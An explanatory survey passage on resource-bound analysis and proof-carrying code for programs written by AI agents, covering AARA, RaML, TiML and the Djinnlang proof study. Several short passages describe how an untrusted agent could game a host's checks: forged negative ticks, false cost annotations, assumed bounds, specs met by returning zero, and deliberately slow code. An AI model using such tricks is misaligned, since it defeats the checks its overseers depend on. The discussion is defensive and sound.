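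A fixed tick for each comparison does not account for the size of the records. To make the charge depend on size, the program has to execute a tick repeatedly, for example once for each character.

Researchers have also calibrated the charges to real hardware. Hoffmann and Jost report that, for one simple embedded processor, a combined analysis gave bounds in clock cycles that were less than 34% above the worst measured running time. The researchers first had to establish the worst-case time of every basic block of machine code the compiler could produce.

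An endless loop with no ticks has a valid bound of zero, because the bound counts only ticks. Ticks can also be negative, to record freed memory, so a hostile author could use them to offset real resource use. A host that checks an agent's program should therefore ignore any ticks the agent wrote and insert its own. The tool that Chu and colleagues built can automatically insert a tick at every function call. With those ticks in place, a finite bound also shows that the program stops, since a program that called functions forever would exceed any finite bound.

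### From heap cells to OCaml programs

Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced AARA in 2003. (Jan Hoffmann, who co-wrote much of the later work, is a different person.) Their system found linear bounds on the heap memory of simple functional programs. They developed it from an earlier language of Hofmann's for programs that never build anything larger than their input. In that language, a program needed a special value for each free memory cell before it could use the cell. Jost replaced those values with numbers in the types, which a solver could fill in.

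The solver's answers were sometimes fractions. For example, a function that adds up neighbouring pairs in a list creates one new cell for every two old ones, so it needs half a unit per element. According to Hoffmann and Jost, this left Hofmann "outright displeased". He wanted to compile the programs into C code that never requests memory, and a memory cell can't be split in half. Requiring whole numbers generally makes linear programming much harder, but Hofmann and Jost proved that a fractional solution to the inequalities AARA produces can always be used to build a whole-number one.

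By 2009 the method covered any resource that each instruction uses in a fixed amount. Work in 2010 added polynomial bounds and support for higher-order functions, which take other functions as arguments, and work in 2011 added bounds that combine several sizes. Resource Aware ML (RaML) implements these methods for programs in OCaml, a functional language. Later research added exponential and logarithmic bounds, and bounds on the average resource use of programs that make random choices.

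RaML's bounds can be much tighter than bounds based on the overall size of the input. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* (Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann, 2023) gives the example of a program that takes a list of numbers and true-or-false values, picks out the numbers, and sorts them with quicksort. RaML calculates that the program creates at most *n*² + *n* list cells, where *n* counts only the numbers. If the list has 1,000 elements and 10 of them are numbers, the bound is 110 cells. Using the full length in the same formula would give 1,001,000.

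At the time, RaML could not do the same for trees whose nodes can have any number of children, such as folders that can contain other folders. Grosen and colleagues extended the theory to these trees and to other data types that contain themselves in nested ways.

### Exceptions and handlers

An exception interrupts a program and makes it jump to code called a handler, which may be in a different function. These jumps are hard to analyse because the time and memory the handler uses depend on where the program was when the exception occurred. Chu and colleagues developed the first automatic analysis that could bound the resource use of programs in which one function handles an exception raised in another.

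The solution is to attach potential to the exception. Code that raises an exception must supply enough units to run the handler. Suppose a program calls sqdist to compare each of three points with a reference point, and a handler that uses one unit takes over whenever the reference point has too few coordinates. Each call to sqdist uses one unit, as does each step inside it. If the three points have five coordinates each, simply adding everything up gives 3 calls, 15 steps and 3 handler runs, or 21 units.

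The new rules give a bound of 18. The exception occurs only when sqdist still has coordinates of the first point to process. The units assigned to those coordinates are unused, so the handler can use one of them. If all the points have five coordinates, no exception occurs and the actual usage is exactly 18 units.

The same idea works for effect handlers, where a program requests a named operation, such as printing a line or storing a value, and a handler carries it out and may then resume the program. This resembles a host call. For each operation, the function's type states how many units the program must hand over with the request and how many it gets back with the answer.

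In one example, a program inserts *n* lists into a store, removes them one by one and steps through each. The bound is 1 + 2*n* plus the total length of the lists. For three lists of four numbers, the bound is 19, covering 3 insertions, 4 removals (the last finds the store empty) and 12 steps through the numbers. A handler may resume the program at most once per request, because resuming it twice could use the same units twice.

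Chu and colleagues tested their tool, RaML+, on programs in Standard ML, a relative of OCaml. It found bounds for 20 benchmark programs, 14 of which earlier methods could not analyse. The researchers worked out the programs' resource use by hand and found that every bound was tight, including the constant factors. The analyses of programs with exceptions took 0.13 seconds or less. The benchmarks were small programs the researchers had written themselves, so the results show which features the tool can handle but not how often it would succeed on ordinary code.

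The researchers designed a 21st program to be impossible to analyse. It keeps its store as a queue in a single list and goes through the whole list at every insertion or removal. The resources an operation uses therefore depend on how much the store holds, which the operation's type cannot express. When the researchers rewrote the queue with two lists, as in the example at the start of this section, the tool found a bound.

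### Proving that a program is expensive

An upper bound lets a host admit a program, but a high upper bound does not prove that the program needs a lot of time or memory, since the bound may be loose. To prove that, the host needs a lower bound, which is an amount the program needs to finish.

*Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis* (Chen and Wang, 2026) presents a type system that proves both upper and lower bounds. An ordinary AARA type guarantees that a program won't run out if a given number of units is available. This system can also prove that if the program finishes, at least some minimum number of units was available. Suppose a program reads a list of true-or-false values, spends 2 units on each "true" and 3 on each "false", and spends 5 more at the end. For *n* values, the system proves a lower bound of 2*n* + 5 and an upper bound of 3*n* + 5. Given 1,000 values, a host can admit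 the program if its budget is at least 3,005 units and refuse it if the budget is below 2,005. For budgets in between, the host can't tell from the types whether the program will run out.

The checker verified lower bounds for all 19 benchmark programs and upper bounds for 14. For three programs the two bounds were equal, which gives their exact resource use. One of these compares two pieces of text in a fixed number of steps, so that an observer can't tell from its running time where they differ.

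Lower bounds can be loose too. For a nested loop, the checker proved a lower bound of 7*n* + 10, the best it could do with linear potential. RaML, which has supported lower bounds for some years, proved *n*² + 7*n* + 10 for the same program. With *n* = 100, the first bound is 710 and the second is 10,710, so a host with a budget of 5,000 could justify refusing the program only with RaML's bound. Chen and Wang compared 34 bounds. Without help, RaML matched 25 of them and improved on three. It recovered the other six only with extra input, such as prescribed potentials or rewritten programs. The main advance is therefore that one system now proves both upper and lower bounds, though a person must still supply intermediate types. If the checker's search fails, the proposed bound may or may not hold.

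### When the solver finds nothing

AARA tools also fail for several reasons more specific than undecidability. If the inequalities have no solution, then no potential function *of the kind the tool considers* can cover the program's resource use under the typing rules. A tool limited to linear potential will fail on the pairwise comparison, and allowing quadratic potential fixes the problem.

Logarithmic bounds are harder for AARA to handle than polynomial ones. Efficient sorting methods take about *n* log *n* steps, but most AARA tools, including RaML+, have no logarithmic potential. When a program takes an element off a list, polynomial potential divides neatly between the element and the rest, whereas logarithmic potential leaves a remainder, log *n* − log(*n* − 1), that the types can't attach to the rest of the list in the same way. Hofmann and Georg Moser proposed a way around this,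 but inferring the annotations then requires solving non-linear constraints.

The rules can also miss how different parts of a program are related. Chen and Wang give the example of a program that tests the same condition twice. If the condition is true, the program spends 3 units and then 2. If it is false, the program spends 2 and then 3. The cost is always 5, but their rules treat each test separately and can prove only that it lies between 4 and 6. A type that gives "true" and "false" separate allowances, as Chu and colleagues' types can, would give a bound of exactly 5, since each value needs 5 units in total.

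The analysis sometimes takes too long. For example, if a function keeps every second element of a list annotated (0, 1), its recursive call needs a type for (2, 1), the call inside that one needs a type for (4, 1), and so on without end. The standard algorithm uses a property of polynomials to end this series, but it still has to analyse the function repeatedly. In *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps*, Kahn, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) calculate that a function with *b* recursive calls needs almost *b*^*d* rounds for a bound of degree *d*, and more if it calls other functions of the same kind. They replace the series with a single formula that covers every level, which cut the analysis of some programs from days to a fraction of a second. The new method can infer the formula for functions that make at most one recursive call each time they run, but it does not cover every program the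 old one could.

RaML analyses OCaml and RaML+ analyses Standard ML, but the agents described earlier mostly run Python and shell commands. Researchers have extended AARA to object-oriented programs, where data structures often contain loops. In a list whose elements point both forwards and backwards, for example, a program can reach the same element by infinitely many routes. AARA assigns potential separately to each route, so only finitely many routes can have a nonzero amount. Hoffmann and Jost report that this makes inference much more difficult.

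A missing bound is therefore weak evidence that a program uses a lot of time or memory. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) reports that RaML found no bound for 10 of the 39 programs in its own benchmark suite. For nine of them, RaML reported that the inequalities had no solution, and for the tenth it timed out after 60 seconds.

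Frontull and colleagues analysed the same 10 programs with their own tool, which explores every path a program can take on inputs up to a chosen size. It records the highest resource use at each size and fits a formula that never falls below those values. The formula was linear for four of the 10 programs. One that RaML could not bound needed at most 1 + *M* units, where *M* is the size of the input. These formulas hold only for the sizes the tool explored, so a host couldn't use them to admit a program that will run on a larger input. Still, nothing in them suggests that the four programs use a lot of resources.

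A host that refused every program without a bound would have refused a quarter of that suite. It would probably refuse a larger share of ordinary code, since the suite was assembled for RaML. An agent could then rewrite some of the refused programs in a form that the tool can analyse, as Chu and colleagues did with the queue.

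## Can an agent prove its program's bound?

An agent can prove its program's bound by sending the host a proof along with the code. The host then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding the bound.

Suppose the customer-records program merges records instead of deleting duplicates. It compares pairs until it finds two records for the same customer, merges them into one and starts again, and it stops when it finds no match. A checker that accepts only loops of known length refuses this program. But every merge leaves one record fewer. When *k* records are left, the program needs at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons to find the next match or to establish that there is none. Adding this up for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives a bound of

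*n*(*n*² − 1)/6 comparisons,

which is 165 for 10 records. A host with a ceiling of 10⁹ comparisons could admit files of up to 1,817 records. The arithmetic is easy to check once somebody has noticed that the program must run out of records to merge.

### A proof that travels with the code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how to divide this work between an untrusted author and a host. The host publishes a safety policy made up of rules and an interface. The rules set out which operations a program may perform and under what conditions. The interface sets out what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it finishes.

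1. The author compiles the program and marks each loop with an invariant, a fact that holds every time the loop comes round. In the merging program, an invariant could be that the number of merges so far plus the number of records left equals *n*.
2. A small tool goes through the machine code and produces a logical formula called a verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program complies with the policy.
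3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. The host runs the same tool on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. The host runs the program as often as it likes, without checking it again.

The host never has to trust the program's author. If somebody alters the code, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also complies. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows only who wrote or compiled the program, and trusted people make mistakes. A valid proof gives the same guarantee whether the agent that wrote the program is careful, manipulated or hostile.

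Necula's checker is small enough that a simple version of its core takes a couple of pages of code, and the host can use it for many policies. Finding the proofs is the hard part, especially the loop invariants. No certificate system can cover every compliant program, but an author who is stuck can change the program. Necula suggests inserting run-time checks at strategic points to make the proof easier. An agent that could not prove how often a loop runs could add a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the bound obvious. The proof would then show that this built-in meter works.

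Necula's main example was a memory policy. The theorem guarantees that a program with a valid proof reads only permitted addresses and that *if* it finishes, its final state is correct. A program that loops forever can meet both conditions. In another experiment, with network packet filters, the policy also required every branch to jump forwards. No instruction could run twice, so the length of the code limited the running time. These filters run inside an operating system's kernel, a use that Necula and Lee describe in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in an interpreted language that checked memory accesses at run time.

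### Certificates for time and memory

Proving a limit on running time requires a policy that covers time. *Resource Bound Certification* (Crary and Weirich, 2000) presents a type system for this purpose and a compiler that automatically turns source programs into certified executables. The bounds can depend on a function's arguments, so the bound on a list-processing function can grow with the list. The system checks bounds but does not find them.

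Mobile Resource Guarantees, a three-year European project, built a complete system for certifying memory use. Aspinall and colleagues write in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* that metering itself uses resources, and that somebody has to program a recovery for each run it stops. Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues describe the finished system in *Mobile Resource Guarantees Evaluation Paper*. The author writes a program in Camelot, a functional language, and the compiler infers a memory bound with Hofmann and Jost's original form of AARA. The compiler then translates the program into bytecode for the Java virtual machine, and the type information into a proof about that bytecode. The host receives the bytecode and the proof, and checks the proof before running the bytecode.

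A simplified version of the type system counts 1 for each list cell created and 0 for everything else, and adds up the counts of successive steps. Each typing rule has a matching rule in a logic about bytecode, where "cost *n*" means that a run ends with at most *n* more cells of memory in use than it started with. The compiler turns the typing into a proof by replaying its steps with the matching rules, which leaves only inequalities between numbers to check.

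The certificates were 22–32% of the size of the code, but the researchers kept them short by writing them as scripts for Isabelle/HOL, a large general-purpose proof assistant. The host therefore needed a full copy of Isabelle/HOL to check a certificate, so its trusted base was far larger than Necula's. Libraries were another gap, because Camelot programs could call Java code and somebody had to annotate each call with its resource use. If an agent wrote those annotations, it could claim that a resource-heavy call used nothing.

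The memory logic also applies only to programs that finish. A program that allocates memory forever never reaches the final state the claim describes, so it can satisfy the claim while exhausting the machine. The project developed a separate logic for proving termination, and a host would need both proofs.

### Keeping the bound through compilation

A bound on source code is useful only if the compiled program stays within it. A compiler may copy variables, create temporary data or add function calls that don't appear in the source. Peng Wang's *Type System for Resource Bounds with Type-Preserving Compilation* (2019) addresses this by putting resource bounds in the types of both the source and target languages. The source language, TiML, is a relative of Standard ML. The target, TiEVM, is a typed version of the bytecode that the Ethereum blockchain uses for smart contracts. Ethereum charges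 for executing this bytecode, measuring the work in gas.

In TiML the programmer writes a size on each data type and a time bound on each recursive function. Take a function that goes through a list of *n* elements and combines them with an operation that takes at most *m* steps. If the cost model counts function calls, the programmer can state a bound of (*m* + 4) × *n*. One round costs *m* + 4 and leaves a list of *n*′ elements, where *n*′ + 1 = *n*. The type checker therefore has to confirm that

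*m* + 4 + (*m* + 4) × *n*′ ≤ (*m* + 4) × *n*.

It passes this inequality to an automatic solver. If the operation takes 3 steps and the list has 100 elements, the bound is 700 steps.

TiML also lets programmers state facts about their data, so it can check bounds that polynomial AARA can't express. For example, a red-black tree is a search tree whose colouring rules keep it balanced. With those rules in the type, TiML verifies that the tree's main operations take logarithmic time. Wang tested TiML on 17 classic algorithms and data structures. Only 127 of the 1,587 lines (8%) contained time annotations, and the checker took less than half a second on each program.

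If the programmer leaves out the exact formula for a function's running time, TiML can sometimes work out how the time grows. A host can't use that growth rate for an admission check, because a function whose running time is proportional to *n* could still take more than 10,000 steps to process 1,000 records.

The compiler carries the types through to the bytecode. In TiEVM, every point that the program can jump to has a type that includes the most gas the program can use from there until it ends. If that figure is 500 at the start of a block and 420 at the point after it, the block uses at most 80. The host checks the bytecode's types, so a compiler error that made the program exceed its stated bound would cause a type error. The host therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler, but it still has to trust TiEVM's rules and the program that checks bytecode against them. Wang used Coq, a proof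 assistant, to prove a core version of TiML sound.

Programmers also need to know what their source code will cost to run. Wang derived a price for each operation in TiML from Ethereum's official prices. These derived prices depend closely on the compiler. The price of a function call, for instance, depends on how many variables the program will still need afterwards, because the compiled code has to save them. Wang left complex optimisations out of the compiler to keep the prices predictable.

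Wang rewrote eight existing smart contracts and ran 36 tests of their functions. No run exceeded its bound. Twenty-six used more than 90% of the bound, and the lowest used 38%, because it took a short path through the code. For this comparison Wang changed one gas price that TiML can't predict accurately, so bounds at the real prices would be looser. Most functions used up to about twice as much gas as the same functions in Solidity, the usual language for such contracts, but one used almost 18 times as much. A program whose bound is easy to prove can therefore be slower.

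Writing the annotations also exposed mistakes in the original code. Wang had to explain why each contract's resource use was bounded, and found places where it was not, such as copying strings of any length.

### Types that count uses and costs

TiML belongs to a family of languages whose types contain quantities. One ancestor is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Ordinary logic lets a proof use an assumption any number of times, but linear logic requires it to use each assumption exactly once, unless the assumption is marked "!", which permits unlimited use. In 1992 Girard, Andre Scedrov and Philip Scott introduced bounded linear logic, which replaces unlimited use with a numerical limit, so that !₂A permits at most two uses of A. As a type, !₂A describes an input that a program may use at most twice.

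Graded types generalise the number to a label, or grade, from any system of quantities that the rules can combine and compare. A grade might count uses, or measure time or memory. The type theory that Mannucci and Thuro published in November 2025 uses grades for cost. Their type □ₛA describes a computation that produces an A and uses at most *s* units. Their main statement, or judgment, has the form

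Γ ⊢(r; b) t : A.

It means that, with the variables in Γ and a budget *r*, the program *t* has type A and bound *b*. Costs can have several parts, such as time, memory and depth, and the rules combine each part separately.

Suppose a function call costs 1 unit and a test costs 1 unit. The function *not* tests a true-or-false value and returns the opposite one. Here is a small program that uses it:

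(λx. if x then not x else x) false

The part in brackets is a function of *x*, and the program applies it to "false". The rules compute the bound from the inside out.

1. The body of *not* makes one test, so its bound is 1.
2. The expression "not x" adds a function call, so its bound is 2.
3. The other branch returns *x* and costs 0. The rules take the larger branch, 2, and add 1 for the test, which makes 3.
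4. Applying the whole function adds 1 for the call, so the program's bound is 4.

The actual cost is 2, because the input is "false" and the program never calls *not*. With the input "true", the cost would be 4. The program can have the type □₅Bool, where Bool is the type of true-or-false values, because 4 ≤ 5. It cannot have the type □₃Bool, even though this run would cost only 2.

The example avoids passing one function to another because these rules can then give a bound that is too low. A grade that counted uses, as in bounded linear logic, would prevent that error by counting the resources a function consumes once for each call.

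The rules don't cover recursion either. Mannucci and Thuro write binary search in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, and prove its bound as a separate theorem. So whoever writes a program with loops still has to write a proof.

Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory*, extend the system with dependent types, which can mention values such as the length of a list. Each function type now includes the cost of a call, and the rules add that cost every time the program calls the function. A function that sums a list of *n* numbers has the type

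Vec(ℕ, *n*) →(*c* × *n* + *d*) ℕ,

where Vec(ℕ, *n*) is the type of lists of exactly *n* numbers, *c* is the cost per element and *d* is a fixed cost. If *c* is 2 and *d* is 1, a list of 1,000 numbers has a bound of 2,001 units. Programs can repeat work only by stepping through a number or a data structure one layer at a time, which guarantees that they finish.

In this version the budget *r* is "operationally inert", meaning that the rules never use it to reject a program. A host therefore has to compare the computed bound with its own budget. This takes a single comparison, but without it the host could accept a program that has a valid type and a bound of a trillion steps.

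Dependent types can also remove a restriction of AARA. Suppose a program creates a function that adds the same 1,000 records to the front of any list. Creating the function copies nothing, but each use copies 1,000 records. AARA would have to store the potential for that copying in the function, and the program could then use that potential only once. Some versions of AARA allow a fixed number of uses, but the type must include that number in advance.

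*Dependently-Typed AARA* (Xu and Di Wang, 2026) separates the potential from the data. Its type for the append function specifies that taking the first list *x* uses 0 units and that each call of the resulting function on a second list uses length(*x*) units. Calling the resulting function twice therefore uses 2,000 units, and the program can call it as often as its budget allows. However, type checking requires reasoning about expressions such as length(*x*), which is harder to automate than solving for a few numbers. Xu and Wang prove that the system is sound and discuss how to automate it.

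### Can agents write the proofs?

In all these systems the author has to do some work that a tool can't, and until recently that meant hiring an expert. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. In the language it describes, a person writes only a specification. For example, the specification for the maximum of a list requires the result to be in the list and every element to be no larger than the result. An agent then writes the program and proves that some output meets the specification, that no input has two different correct outputs, and that the program produces the correct one and always finishes. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks everything.

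The researchers gave two agents, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT 6 Astra in Codex, specifications for three programs: a Sudoku solver, an LZ77 data compressor, and an interpreter for a small programming language. The table gives the figures for the first version that passed. The costs are list prices, but the study ran on subscriptions.

| | Sudoku solver | Compressor | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
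| Lines of specification | 70 | 81 | 166 |
| Claude: lines of code / proof | 303 / 929 | 448 / 2,339 | 257 / 655 |
| Claude: cost and time | $51, 1.8 hours | $236, 6.3 hours | $73, 1.3 hours |
| GPT: lines of code / proof | 76 / 348 | 72 / 206 | 187 / 395 |
| GPT: cost and time | $4.31, 13 minutes | $8.87, 23 minutes | $3.02, 13 minutes |

Both agents completed all 256 required pieces of code and proof. Claude wrote 3.9 lines of proof for every line of code, and GPT wrote 2.8. Each agent then had one round to make its programs faster. Including that round, Claude took 21 hours and cost $1,026, while GPT took 33 minutes and cost about $47.

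GPT also wrote the Djinnlang compiler from a 4,088-line specification. It produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. In the process, it found four errors in the draft specification, each of which made a required proof impossible.

*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) found far less success with smaller models. Six models with public weights each tried to prove the same 100 theorems from real Coq projects. Coq accepted 21 of the 600 proofs, or 3.5%. Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Llama 3.3 proved 8, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1 and the other three models proved none. No model proved a theorem whose human-written proof was long.

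The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the models. Ryan and colleagues allowed only one attempt per theorem. The agents in the Djinnlang study could run the verifier, read its error messages and try again, and Claude took 794 turns to finish the compressor. They could also write their programs in whatever form made the proofs easiest, whereas the Coq theorems came from existing projects. An agent trying to run its own code has both advantages. Still, three specifications and a compiler are a small sample, and the researchers chose the three partly because they were easy to specify elegantly.

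### A proof of correctness is not a proof of cost

Djinnlang specifications don't cover time or memory, so a program can meet its specification and still be slow or run out of memory. After optimisation, GPT's programs ran between 9 and 370 times slower than Claude's, depending on the task. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 47.8 seconds. GPT's first solver was still running after 900 seconds, although it came with a proof that it would finish. Its first compressor crashed on every timed workload because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The proofs were valid for an idealised machine with an unlimited stack.

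Henniger and colleagues recognise that an agent could exploit this by writing a correct program that is deliberately slow on some inputs. They plan to let specifications include performance limits.

Neither study asked a model to prove a resource bound. The Djinnlang results make it plausible that agents could, because a step count is another number to reason about. The host can add a counter to the finished code, as it would insert ticks, and the agent can then prove that the counter never exceeds the bound. If the specification instead required the program to return its own step count and capped that count at *n*², an agent could meet it by writing a program that always returns zero.

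A limit on steps must also translate into a limit on real time. The interpreter in the Djinnlang study stops after a set number of steps, and both agents proved that their versions stop at exactly the right one. A billion steps took 18.5 seconds on Claude's version and 189 seconds on GPT's. A proof about Dafny code also depends on Dafny translating the code correctly into C#, and on everything that runs the result. TiEVM avoids the translation problem by checking the final bytecode, and Ethereum has an official gas cost for every instruction. Ordinary processors have no equivalent table of times, because the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor has recently done.

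### Who writes the statement?

A host can misinterpret a bound even when the proof is valid. In TiML, the programmer chooses how to measure the size of each data type. For example, a program might read a list of invoices and count up to the largest amount on any of them. An agent could prove a bound of 5*n* steps, where *n* is that amount. If the host took *n* to be the number of invoices, it would calculate a bound of 50 steps for a list of ten. If the largest amount were 1,000,000, the actual bound would be 5,000,000 steps.

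The host should therefore write the statement, including what *n* measures, and leave only the proof to the agent. Necula's scheme does this by having the host define the policy. Djinnlang's checker similarly regenerates the required statements from the specification and rejects any solution that has altered them.

It also searches the agent's file for commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. Such commands have legitimate uses, as in Wang's red-black tree, which relies on an assumed fact about logarithms. But if a host accepted an agent's assumptions, the agent could simply assume the bound it was supposed to prove.

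Checking a proof also uses resources, and a hostile author could send a proof designed to take a long time to check. Djinnlang limits Dafny to 120 seconds per statement. A host that relies on proofs therefore still needs a time limit, at least for the checker.

Resource bounds are easier to specify than correctness because a host can use the same statement for every program, for example that the program will make at most 10⁹ comparisons on the file provided. A correctness specification is different for every task, and somebody has to get it right each time. A bound that is true but far too loose does no damage, because the host compares it with the budget and refuses the program.

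The effort of a proof is harder to justify for the short programs that coding agents write all day. The fastest proof in the Djinnlang study took 13 minutes, whereas a coding agent's shell commands take a few seconds on average. Proving only a resource bound should take less work than proving full correctness, and TiML's annotations suggest that the extra text can be short. Even so, a meter would stop most one-off scripts with far less effort. Henniger and colleagues recommend their method for software that people write once and depend on for a long time. For an agent, that would mean a tool that it or other agents will run thousands of times, since the host has to check the proof only once.

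## Can a language allow only cheap programs?

A programming language can guarantee that every program written in it runs in polynomial time. Whoever writes the program doesn't have to supply a bound or a proof, because following the language's rules is enough. Researchers call the design of such languages implicit computational complexity. The rules also exclude many fast programs, and a polynomial-time program can still run for far longer than a host can allow.

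None of this contradicts Gajser's theorem that no algorithm can tell which programs run in polynomial time, because the language needs only one polynomial-time program for each *function* that has one, and can leave out the rest. A function here is a relation between inputs and outputs, so insertion sort and quicksort are different algorithms that compute the same function.

### Cobham's explicit limit

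Alan Cobham gave the first description of this kind in the 1960s. He built programs from a few basic operations on binary numbers and a form of recursion that removes one digit at a time:

f(0, x) = g(x)

f(yi, x) = hᵢ(y, x, f(y, x)).

Here yi is the number y with the binary digit i (0 or 1) added at the end. To compute f on a number, the program computes f on the number without its last digit, then applies h₀ or h₁ depending on that digit. One million has 20 binary digits, so the recursion takes 20 rounds.

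Even 20 rounds can be too many if each one doubles the length of the result. Cobham therefore allowed a recursion only if its result never exceeds the value of some other function j already in the language:

f(y, x) ≤ j(y, x).

Cobham also needed a basic operation that multiplies the lengths of its inputs, so that the limits could be large enough. Given numbers with 10 and 20 digits, it produces a number with 201 digits.

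However, somebody has to prove the inequality for every y and x, which is the kind of work the language was supposed to spare the host. In *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions* (1992), Bellantoni and Cook showed how to drop both the inequality and the multiplying operation.

### Safe recursion

Bellantoni and Cook divide the inputs of every function into normal and safe ones, and write the normal ones first: f(x; a). A program may recurse on a normal input. With a safe input it may only perform small operations, such as adding a digit, removing a digit, or choosing between two values according to the last digit. The recursion scheme is

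f(0, x; a) = g(x; a)

f(yi, x; a) = hᵢ(y, x; a, f(y, x; a)).

The result of the recursive call, f(y, x; a), goes into a safe position of hᵢ. A second rule keeps it there by letting a program fill a normal position only with a value computed entirely from normal inputs. *Cyclic Implicit Complexity* (2021) explains that values can therefore move from normal positions to safe ones, but not the other way.

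Joining two binary strings follows the rules. Let 0 stand for the empty string, and let sᵢ be the operation that adds the digit i at the end of a safe input:

⊕(0; y) = y

⊕(xi; y) = sᵢ(; ⊕(x; y)).

Running ⊕(101; 11) adds the digits 1, 0 and 1 to the string 11 and gives 11101. In each round the program does nothing to the recursive result except add one digit, so the language accepts it.

Repeated doubling breaks the rules:

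exp(xi) = ⊕(exp(x); exp(x)).

Each round joins the previous result to itself. The language rejects this program because ⊕ recurses on its first input, so that input must be normal, while exp(x) is a recursive result and must stay safe. If the language allowed it, a 40-digit input would turn a one-digit starting string into one of 2⁴⁰ digits, or about 1.1 trillion.

Slower growth is still possible. The program

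#(zi;) = ⊕(zi; #(z;))

adds a copy of the current *input* in each round, so an input of 10 digits gives 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. Since # has only normal inputs, a program can apply # again to the finished output and get 1,540 digits. The text of the program fixes how many times it does this, whereas exp doubles its result once for every digit of the input.

Bellantoni and Cook prove that for every function f in the language there is a polynomial q such that

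length of f(x; a) ≤ q(lengths of the normal inputs) + length of the longest safe input.

A large value in a safe position therefore adds its length only once. If each round of a recursion adds at most q digits, n rounds add at most n × q, which is still a polynomial. All values stay short enough, and recursions take few enough rounds, for the whole program to run in polynomial time.

They also prove the converse, that every polynomial-time function has a program in the language. The proof starts from a program in Cobham's language, uses # and ⊕ to build a string at least as long as the number of rounds that program needs, and then counts down along the string. The programs with only normal inputs therefore compute exactly the polynomial-time functions. To check a program, a host only has to look at which side of the semicolon each value is on.

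*Pointers in Recursion* (2019) uses similar labels to limit memory. It defines a language for the functions that need only logarithmic memory, which is roughly enough to store a fixed number of pointers into the input.

### Insertion sort has the same shape as doubling

Insertion sort puts a list in order by sorting everything after the first element and then inserting that element in its place:

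sort([a | ℓ]) = insert(a, sort(ℓ)).

To find the right place, insert has to go through the list that sort(ℓ) returned. It therefore recurses on the result of a recursive call, as exp does, so safe recursion rejects it. Aehlig and Schwichtenberg, in *A syntactical analysis of non-size-increasing polynomial time computation*, point out that insert, unlike exp, doesn't make its data any larger. It receives one element and a list, and returns a list with one more element. The labels "normal" and "safe" don't record this difference.

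The customer-records program has the same problem. A natural way to remove duplicates is to remove them from the rest of the file first, then compare the first record with those that remain. Safe recursion rejects this, but it accepts a version that compares each record with all the earlier ones in the original file. If a file of a million records contains only 1,000 different ones, the rejected version makes at most 10⁹ comparisons and the accepted version makes about 5 × 10¹¹, although both run in polynomial time.

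### Paying with free memory cells

Martin Hofmann's *Linear Types and Non Size-Increasing Polynomial Time Computation* (1999) solved the problem by forbidding growth instead. AARA developed from his language, LFPL, which represents each free memory cell by a value of a special type, written ◇ and called "diamond".

- Adding an element to a list uses up one diamond.
- Taking an element off a list gives one diamond back.
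- No program can create a diamond, and a program may use each variable at most once.

A list of *n* elements therefore holds *n* diamonds, and no program can return a list longer than its input lists put together. A program can't double a list, because removing an element releases one diamond and adding two elements requires two. Insertion sort is possible because it removes the first element, sorts the rest, and passes the element and its diamond to the insert function, which needs exactly one new cell.

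Using each variable only once changes how people write programs. A comparison uses up both items it compares, so in Aehlig and Schwichtenberg's version it returns them along with the answer. Programs can still copy values that contain no diamonds, such as true-or-false values, but not lists.

The ban on reuse has to cover functions as well as data. *LFPL* (Jan Hoffmann, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through a list and, for each element, replaces a function with one that calls the old function twice. No list grows, yet after 40 elements the final function makes 2⁴⁰ calls to the original. The repeated part of a recursion also may not use variables from outside it, because a program could then use a single diamond ten times to build a list of ten elements.

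Under these rules, no recursion over a list can take more rounds than there are diamonds in the input. Aehlig and Schwichtenberg use this to calculate a polynomial bound from the program's text, whose degree is the nesting depth of the recursions. For insertion sort they get at most *n*² comparisons. The actual number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a host that allows at most 10⁹ comparisons would admit lists of up to 31,622 elements when it could have admitted 44,721. Hoffmann proves a similar result with a proof assistant. If each function call and each step of a recursion counts as one unit, the polynomial for reversing a list is 2*n* + 4, or 2,004 units for 1,000 elements.

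The same calculation can count calls to an operation from outside the language, even if that operation doesn't run in polynomial time. A host could use this to limit how many host calls a program makes, though the polynomial would not include the work each call causes.

Diamonds limit memory less reliably. Hoffmann and Jost explain that Hofmann's compiler to C handled only programs that do not pass functions around, and these received all their memory through their input. In the full language, a program can store data inside functions without using diamonds. Hoffmann uses this to build a store for *n*² items, or any other polynomial number, that uses diamonds only while the program reads or writes. With 1,000 diamonds, a program could keep a million items in memory. A host would still need to cap memory or forbid storing functions as data.

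### Limiting copies

Girard's light linear logic (1998) controls copying without counting anything. It uses linear logic's "!" marks, which permit copying, to divide a program into layers, and it prevents values from moving between them. Running one layer can roughly square the size of the program and its data. The program's text fixes the number of layers, so the growth stays polynomial, although three layers can raise the size to about the eighth power.

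*Light Types for Polynomial Time Computation in Lambda Calculus* presents a type system based on this idea. Its programs on binary lists compute exactly the polynomial-time functions, and a tool can infer the types in polynomial time. The paper also includes an insertion sort.

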